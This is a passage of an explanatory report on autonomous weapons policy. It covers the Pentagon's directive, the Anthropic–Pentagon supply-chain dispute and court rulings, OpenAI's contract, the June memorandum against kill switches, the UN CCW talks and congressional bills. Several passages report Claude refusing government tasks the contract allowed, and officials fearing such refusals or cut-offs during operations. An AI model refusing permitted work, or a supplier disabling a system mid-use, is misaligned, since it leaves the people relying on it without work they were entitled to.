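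Other checks have also lost staff, leaving fewer people whose job is to slow down a bad attack or a bad weapon. The April doctrine includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but Hegseth had already cut most of the staff who do this work. KJZZ reports that the GAO does not expect the Pentagon to fill the vacancies in the office that helps teach its principles for responsible AI.

The Senate draft is the main sign of resistance. It would turn the directive's senior review into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it aims to regulate autonomous weapons rather than stop them. Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill in November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*). Senator Jack Reed co-wrote the bill behind most of the committee's text. He is in line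 to chair the committee from January (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). The text does not depend on his party alone, because the Republican majority accepted it in June.

### What the United States never promised

Defenders of US policy can reasonably object to the word "erosion". Commanders want predictable weapons because their troops' lives may depend on them. West and Strasiser wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. The law of war also binds commanders whether or not a person approves each attack.

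Washington also never promised that a person would approve each attack. Even specialists can get this wrong. Small Wars Journal suggests that an updated directive may retain "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the present directive contains none. Some practices that critics call erosion are therefore consistent with the written policy, though not always with what officials say in public:

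| Practice | US directive | Assurance that AI does not select targets and a human is always in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its link and hits the lorry its pilot chose | Allows it | Consistent |
| One operator approves 100 targets in a minute | Sets no minimum time, but the judgment must be "appropriate" | Consistent in words only |
| A swarm approved only as semi-autonomous attacks any tank it finds | Forbids it | Contradicts it |
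| Drones choose which people to attack in a building, after senior approval | Allows it | Contradicts it |
| The same drones skip senior review under a waiver | Allows it | Contradicts it |

The defence is right about terminal guidance and about weapons that officials have properly reviewed, but it is weaker on enforcement. Enforcement often comes after people have died, and the Pentagon has not released its own investigation of the attack in Minab. Predictability also depends on testing, so commanders who want reliable weapons have reason to oppose the cuts to the testing office.

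The Pentagon could make the public assurances binding by adding them to the directive, but neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version includes them. Someone who has heard only the assurances would reasonably think that US policy rules out the drones in the last two rows.

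## Limits set by AI companies

A company that supplies AI to the Pentagon can insist on stricter limits than those in US policy. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by trying to shut it out of defence work. The dispute was about a possible future use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports no public sign that the Pentagon runs Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

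### How a supplier can limit military use

| Limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer agrees not to use the product for certain purposes | The customer demands new terms, or breaks the old ones unnoticed |
| Usage policy | The company publishes rules for its customers | The company rewrites the rules or grants an exception |
| Technical restriction | The model refuses certain requests, or separate software blocks them | The company removes it, or the software cannot tell what a request is for |
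| Refusal to sell | The company does not supply the product | The customer goes to a competitor or uses a model that anyone can download |

A company can't enforce a contract unless it knows what its customer is doing, which is difficult to find out on a classified network. Technical restrictions rely less on trusting the customer, but a request to count the lorries in a satellite picture looks much the same whether the user is planning food deliveries or an air strike.

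A company that refuses to sell its AI for a particular use prevents that use only if every other capable supplier also refuses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, the chance of all four refusing would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. In practice their choices affect one another, because a company that refuses leaves more business for the others.

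### Google and the robot makers

Google made the best-known early pledge. Thousands of its employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, which involved helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, but it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. It also let its Maven contract run out. Other companies took over the work, and the project grew into the Maven system that US forces used in the war with Iran.

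In February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out. Its executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and Google could drop it without anyone's permission. A year later, more than 100 Google workers asked for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Google's Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026).

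In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence. In 2024 a robot dog with a rifle on its back appeared in a Chinese army exercise in Cambodia. It looked like a model made by Unitree, which signed the letter and has denied selling to the Chinese military. Unitree may have kept its promise, since any buyer can resell a general-purpose robot or fit a gun to it.

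### How the Anthropic dispute began

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses" (SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026)). Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

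Relations worsened after reports that US forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Anthropic asked how the military was using its model, which made officials worry that the company might try to block some operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have asked about an operation without objecting to it.

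Amodei (2026) gave his final refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). He argued that today's best AI models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He was also concerned that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

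Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he supported the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine. His two limits did not cover software that suggests targets for people to approve. Claude could therefore have helped choose targets in Iran, as some reports claim it did, without breaking either limit.

The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how it operates (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). According to Amodei, officials threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because the first implies that Claude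 is a danger and the second that it is essential. A government could consistently consider a product essential and its maker unreliable, but banning the product would conflict with the aim of securing its supply.

### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

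The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to contractors who used Claude directly in their Pentagon work. He offered to keep supplying the model at nominal cost during the transition. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military went on using Claude in the bombing of Iran.

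Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The results were different:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: left it in force for the time being |
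| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The appeals court's April ruling concerned the other designation and left the San Francisco injunction in place. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly wrote that month that the court had undone the injunction.

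In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. An internal Pentagon memo had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. Lin also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running on national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her view that Claude was "no riskier to the national security than any other ‘black box’" model. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

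The Washington judges drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases in wartime (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

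In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

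By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited times when Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

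Anthropic objects that this reading of the law could reach every government contractor. The objection is serious because every AI company decides how its model behaves and most send updates. If ordinary design choices can make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon can threaten any company that refuses its terms. The majority did point to a specific reason for singling out Anthropic, its refusal to accept a contract term, but that makes the designation look even more like a bargaining tool.

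The government urged the full appeals court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant one. The forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

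For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the September ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His complaint does not match Anthropic's claim that it had offered to drop all but two restrictions. Michael may have meant the company's standard terms, which prohibit designing weapons.

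### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could have obtained limits that the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic.

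In the published contract language, OpenAI agreed that its models could be used for "all lawful purposes", but would not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's weapons directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause may rule out very little, and it is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect.

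Besides relying on the clause, OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers instead of installing them on weapons, controls its own safety software and has engineers with security clearance working alongside the government. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that loses its radio link, like the later V2Us in Ukraine, but less so for a connected swarm, because a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to simpler drones. OpenAI's own filters would then have to detect what the model was doing.

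It is also unclear whether the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI says later changes would not matter because the contract refers to today's laws and policies. In the published extract, however, the directive's 2023 date appears only in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Settling the point would require the full contract, which is not public.

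OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke it. OpenAI would first have to discover the breach, and it might hesitate to end the agreement after what happened to Anthropic.

In July OpenAI published broader principles for national security work. The company recognises that reviewers may defer to software or have too little time, and promises to look beyond whether a human is "nominally in the loop". But it also says that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People may instead set the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. A swarm sent to attack any tank in a valley for an hour could meet that standard, although it would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

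OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which introduced the principles, repeats the ban on directing autonomous weapons and calls it consistent with them. The two are consistent only because the ban is stricter, so OpenAI could drop it from a future contract without breaking its principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) blurs this difference by attributing the flat ban to the principles themselves.

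### What the June memorandum demands of suppliers

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 makes it harder for companies to keep control of what they sell. It directs agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this a ban on "kill switches".

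The order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy covers subcontractors too. Agencies also had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, which makes any single company's refusal less effective. By June the Pentagon was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

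The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" or expressly forbid suppliers from negotiating limits before a sale. Its effect on a model trained to refuse certain tasks is less clear. Anthropic could argue that such a model works as delivered, while an officer who gets a refusal during an operation would say that the company had prevented its use. OpenAI has a similar problem, because updating its filters could count as a material change, which would require approval from the customer those filters are meant to restrain.

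Under the memorandum's waivers, the government can keep using suppliers it cannot easily replace. Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos, and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it.

### Who should decide

The argument for the government is partly about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. Elon Musk exercised similar control over a military operation in 2022, when he refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

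A company that refuses to sell its model for one purpose does not set the rules of war. The Pentagon could look for other suppliers, and it did. Companies would set the rules in practice only if all of them refused, or if one that refused had a model nobody could match.

Congress has also had little say so far. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, though the dispute has prompted several bills. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can change itself. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves the Pentagon to make many of the decisions about its own use of the product.

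An AI company's judgment deserves the most weight when it concerns reliability, because the company has seen the test results and knows how its model fails. Amodei's claim is plausible given how badly recognition software can perform in unfamiliar places, but he published no error rates for Claude in weapons. A refusal based on unreliability should end if tests show that the product has become reliable enough. A company that thinks a use is wrong can still refuse, but its engineers have no special authority on the moral question.

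The timing of a limit also matters, because a customer that knows about it before buying can plan around the gap or go elsewhere. A company that cuts off software during an operation can put soldiers and civilians in danger, so the memorandum's rule against disabling systems is reasonable. Anthropic's two exceptions were public, and Lin found no real basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. The Pentagon had a good case for changing supplier, but a poor one for trying to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

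Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Its contract was worth at most $200 million, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small company that sells target-recognition software only to armies is much less free to turn down a customer, although its product is far closer to the decision to fire.

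## Attempts at binding rules

A treaty or a law could bind every arms company, including one too small to refuse an army's business. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Many more states want a treaty that bans some of these weapons and limits the rest. The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules.

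### Arguments for a ban

The moral objection is that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a stored description. Better software would not remove this objection, which applies even to a weapon that never hits a civilian. But soldiers already kill people they have never seen. When an artillery crew shells a wood, it is hard to explain why the men in it die with more dignity than men a drone has picked out. One possible answer is that the crew decided to attack that wood at that moment, while the commander of a searching drone decides only that anyone who fits a description will die. This answer is more persuasive for a drone that searches a town for hours than for one that flies straight to a trench, and it gives no reason to ban a gun that shoots down missiles.

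Supporters of a ban also fear that nobody will answer for wrongful deaths. The law of war places duties on states and people, not machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN experts' talks, told bdnews24 (2026) that some states see a gap there. A commander who sends a drone to kill civilians is as guilty as one who orders soldiers to do it. The hard case is when a commander launches a tested weapon in good faith and it kills a family. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so a court might convict nobody.

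Human mistakes can also go unpunished. The Pentagon punished no one for the 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Autonomy probably widens this existing accountability gap, because the commander, the programmer and the tester can each blame the others. Precise rules would help, because it is easier to prove that a commander ignored a time limit than that he used poor judgment.

In its August submission to the talks, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) "finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It is worried about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A weapon that attacked surrendering soldiers could break the rule against giving "no quarter", which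 means refusing to take prisoners. Police might use the same weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

The best counterexample to the Red Cross position is a trench with no civilians nearby, where almost everyone a drone detected would be a fighter. The drone could not recognise a wounded man, but neither can artillery, and armies lawfully shell trenches. The Red Cross position is therefore a judgement about risk and does not prove that every such attack would be illegal. Published tests of recognition software support that judgement for towns.

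The ICRC and the UN human rights office warn that weapons built to find and attack people could reach armed groups and criminals. A treaty could help mainly by stopping mass production, as Russell argued.

### Arguments against

Russia argues that existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

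The law of war already applies, as both say, but its general rules do not specify how long a weapon may search, over how large an area, or whether it may target people at all. Two armies could therefore set different limits for the same drone on the same mission. Austria warned the September meeting about this "myriad of national approaches". States have previously written special rules for a weapon that general law already covered. In 1995 they added a protocol to the CCW that banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war.

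The argument that machines may spare civilians is harder to answer. A US paper of March 2018, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, lists five kinds of benefit:

- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves
- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians
- better forecasts of an attack's effects
- automated identification, selection and engagement of targets
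- machines that reduce the need for soldiers to fire at once in self-defence

Of these benefits, only automated targeting could require a weapon to choose its own target, so a ban would not affect most of them. The paper's claim about accuracy is plausible when the targets are radars and missiles but unproven when they are people in a town. If tests showed that software made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to rely on the moral argument.

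Autonomous weapons could kill more civilians in total even if they kill fewer per attack, because armies may attack more often when attacks are cheap. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks that kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 200 in total. If autonomous weapons halve that average but the army makes 3,000 attacks, 300 civilians die.

Opponents also say rivals would not comply. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. In *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), its report on the November conference, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but not its neighbours.

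This is a serious drawback, though how serious depends on what the treaty bans. The blinding-laser protocol has 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, but the weapon they gave up had little military value. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require states to give up more military capability. A state could still use autonomous weapons to defend itself against tanks, ships and missiles, but not against infantry.

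### The two-tier proposal

Many states and campaigners favour a treaty that takes a "two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations", as described in *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, a campaign statement reposted by Sharing4Good. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot predict and limit, and those that target people. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

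The ICRC's draft clause would ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, no matter how accurate the weapon is. The wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants states to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. A tank keeps its military purpose, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while carrying soldiers may be taking children to school by the time a drone finds it.

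Applied to the weapons discussed so far, the ICRC's version would work roughly like this:

| Weapon | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship | Allowed, with limits | A missile is military by nature, and the crew can switch the gun off |
| Loitering munition that hunts military radars | Allowed, with limits on area and time | The target is military by nature, but a radar may stand beside a school |
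| Loitering munition that attacks any lorry | Not allowed | A lorry is military only while an army uses it |
| Swarm that searches a valley for tanks | Allowed if its behaviour is predictable | Drones that work well alone may interfere with one another |
| Micro-drone swarm that searches a building for people | Banned | People trigger the attack |
| Swarm that attacks only people an operator has picked individually | Outside the treaty if the operator also decides when to attack | The weapon does not choose its target, so only the general law applies |

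The clause on people applies only when detecting a person triggers the weapon, so a drone could attack a tank with three soldiers inside but not a soldier walking beside it. This distinction has a practical basis, because software can recognise a tank far more reliably than it can judge whether someone on foot is still fighting.

The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is the less exact of the two. A user launching a Harpy doesn't know which radar it will strike, so the test has to concern the type of target, the area and the likely harm to civilians, not whether the user knows the exact target. The clauses set no maximum error rate, so governments could disagree about whether a weapon is predictable enough.

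### What the UN experts agreed

The CCW talks became formal in 2017, when a Group of Governmental Experts took them over. A review conference in December 2021 agreed to continue the talks but not to start negotiating a treaty, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to write a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the possible contents of an agreement that might or might not be binding.

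In den Bosch led this work with a draft he kept revising, called the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. A year later the number had reached 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

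The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide the specific target and the timing. 日本時事新聞 lists these measures among those they agreed:

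- States should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should set suitable limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation.
- They should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible.
- They should take steps against biased data and automation bias.
- Responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

The limits on time and area are the most useful, but "suitable" is as vague as "appropriate" in US policy.

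Earlier drafts were stricter. The rolling text of December 2025 restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, but the draft of July 2026 no longer included that rule. The July draft still required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states in August to keep these requirements. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped all four, along with references to design, development and ethics, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version does not ban targeting people.

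In den Bosch called the agreement "a monumental result". Austria said it fell well below expectations and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that the elements created no new legal duties, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey's condition fairly describes the agreement, which settled wording about the law more than it made new law.

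### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. The main proposals differed over legal force and speed:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
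| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It had already promoted one such text, a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. This flexibility helps when the technology changes every year, but it also lets a government drop a commitment that becomes inconvenient.

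The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites Politico's report that Russia used this power all week to prevent formal negotiations and to keep out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued talks informally to get round the veto. EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

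Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Stanciuc reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The conference announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on 21 November. It failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

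Under the adopted text, which the UN will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11, the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus without prejudging its nature. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the text. The experts are to consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether it needs further development. They must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Their first session starts on 1 March 2027, and they report to the parties in 2028.

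Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The decision is a small step forward, because the experts will now draft an agreement instead of listing what one might contain. But it postpones the main dispute, and the states that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028. Even a protocol agreed then would need time to take effect. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years, and it faced far less opposition.

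### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block it. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

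The resolutions differ, so their vote totals do not measure support for a single proposal. The resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. None of the resolutions is binding, and a vote for negotiations does not commit a state to sign the result.

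But a majority could start treaty talks outside the CCW. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, named the Assembly as a possible forum, according to Anews. States have worked around failed talks before. After CCW talks in 1996 failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, and they finished it the next year. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, but the Assembly adopted it by vote within days.

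A treaty made this way could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW experts left out. Its main weakness would be that the United States, Russia and China would probably stay out of it, as they have stayed out of the landmine treaty. Supporters have to choose between a weak text that major military powers might accept and a strong one that would at first bind mostly states without such weapons.

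### Checking what software does

Inspectors can count missiles and test a factory for nerve agents, but whether a drone needs human approval to fire may depend only on a software setting. A state could switch the approval requirement on before an inspection and off afterwards. The state would also be reluctant to show rivals its targeting code, which might help them build better decoys.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the human decision instead of the machine. Armies would keep tamper-proof records of the command behind each attack. Such a system could use a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the code, but nobody can work out the contents from the code alone. The procedure would have three steps:

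1. The control station saves what the operator saw, which target the operator chose, and when.
2. Software calculates a hash and sends it to an international body, while the army keeps the record secret.
3. After a disputed attack, the body asks for the record, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the army sent the hash, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the operator looked carefully. An operator who approves 100 targets in a minute still leaves 100 valid records. An army could also leave an attack out of the system. Inspectors who found a wreck with no record would have reason to be suspicious, but they would first have to prove whose drone it was.

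Spot checks could catch frequent cheating. If a share f of attacks lacks a genuine human command and inspectors examine n attacks at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one attack in 20 breaks the rules, checking 60 attacks gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. In the earlier model of two rival states, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 95 per cent cuts the minimum weight each state must place on the future from 0.91 to 0.51, which makes restraint much easier to sustain. But the checks work only if inspectors choose the attacks and can recognise a false record, and a government at war would want to choose which records to show.

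A ban on targeting people might be easier to check than a general duty of human control. If drones without a radio link repeatedly hit people on foot, the wrecks and the victims would be strong evidence of a violation, since nobody could have picked a moving person before launch. For a drone with a working link, investigators would still need the records. By dropping traceability from their text, the experts therefore removed one of the more practical ideas from the talks.

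### Congress

In the United States, Congress could write limits into law without waiting for other countries. So far it has mostly demanded information, through the annual defence acts. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties:

- The defense secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days, with reasons (2024 act).
- The Pentagon must report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed (2025 act).
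- It must notify Congress of any waiver under the directive (2026 act).

These duties make it harder for the Pentagon to use the waiver or rewrite the policy in secret. But they do not require Congress's consent, and the law does not make the reports public, so the committees could know of an approved weapon that voters have never heard about.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would go further. It would require records of target selection, make senior review a legal duty and write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons and have a fail-safe way to take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. A strict reading of this requirement would rule out a drone that cuts its radio link before searching for targets. Congress would need to decide whether the requirement also covers a missile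 that nobody can recall after launch. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The House committee's version is weaker. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the details to the department. Congress was still negotiating the final act in November, so neither version was law.

Several senators have proposed stricter bills. MeriTalk reports that Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. Her bill comes closest to requiring a human in the loop. Adam Schiff's bill would give a designated commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons.

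The effect of such a bill would depend on its wording. A commander could claim to have kept "final authority" over a swarm by approving its mission or by holding a veto, and either would let the drones choose whom to attack. A requirement for "explicit human authorisation" is stronger if it applies to each target than if one authorisation can cover every target in a valley. None of the three bills appears to have become law.
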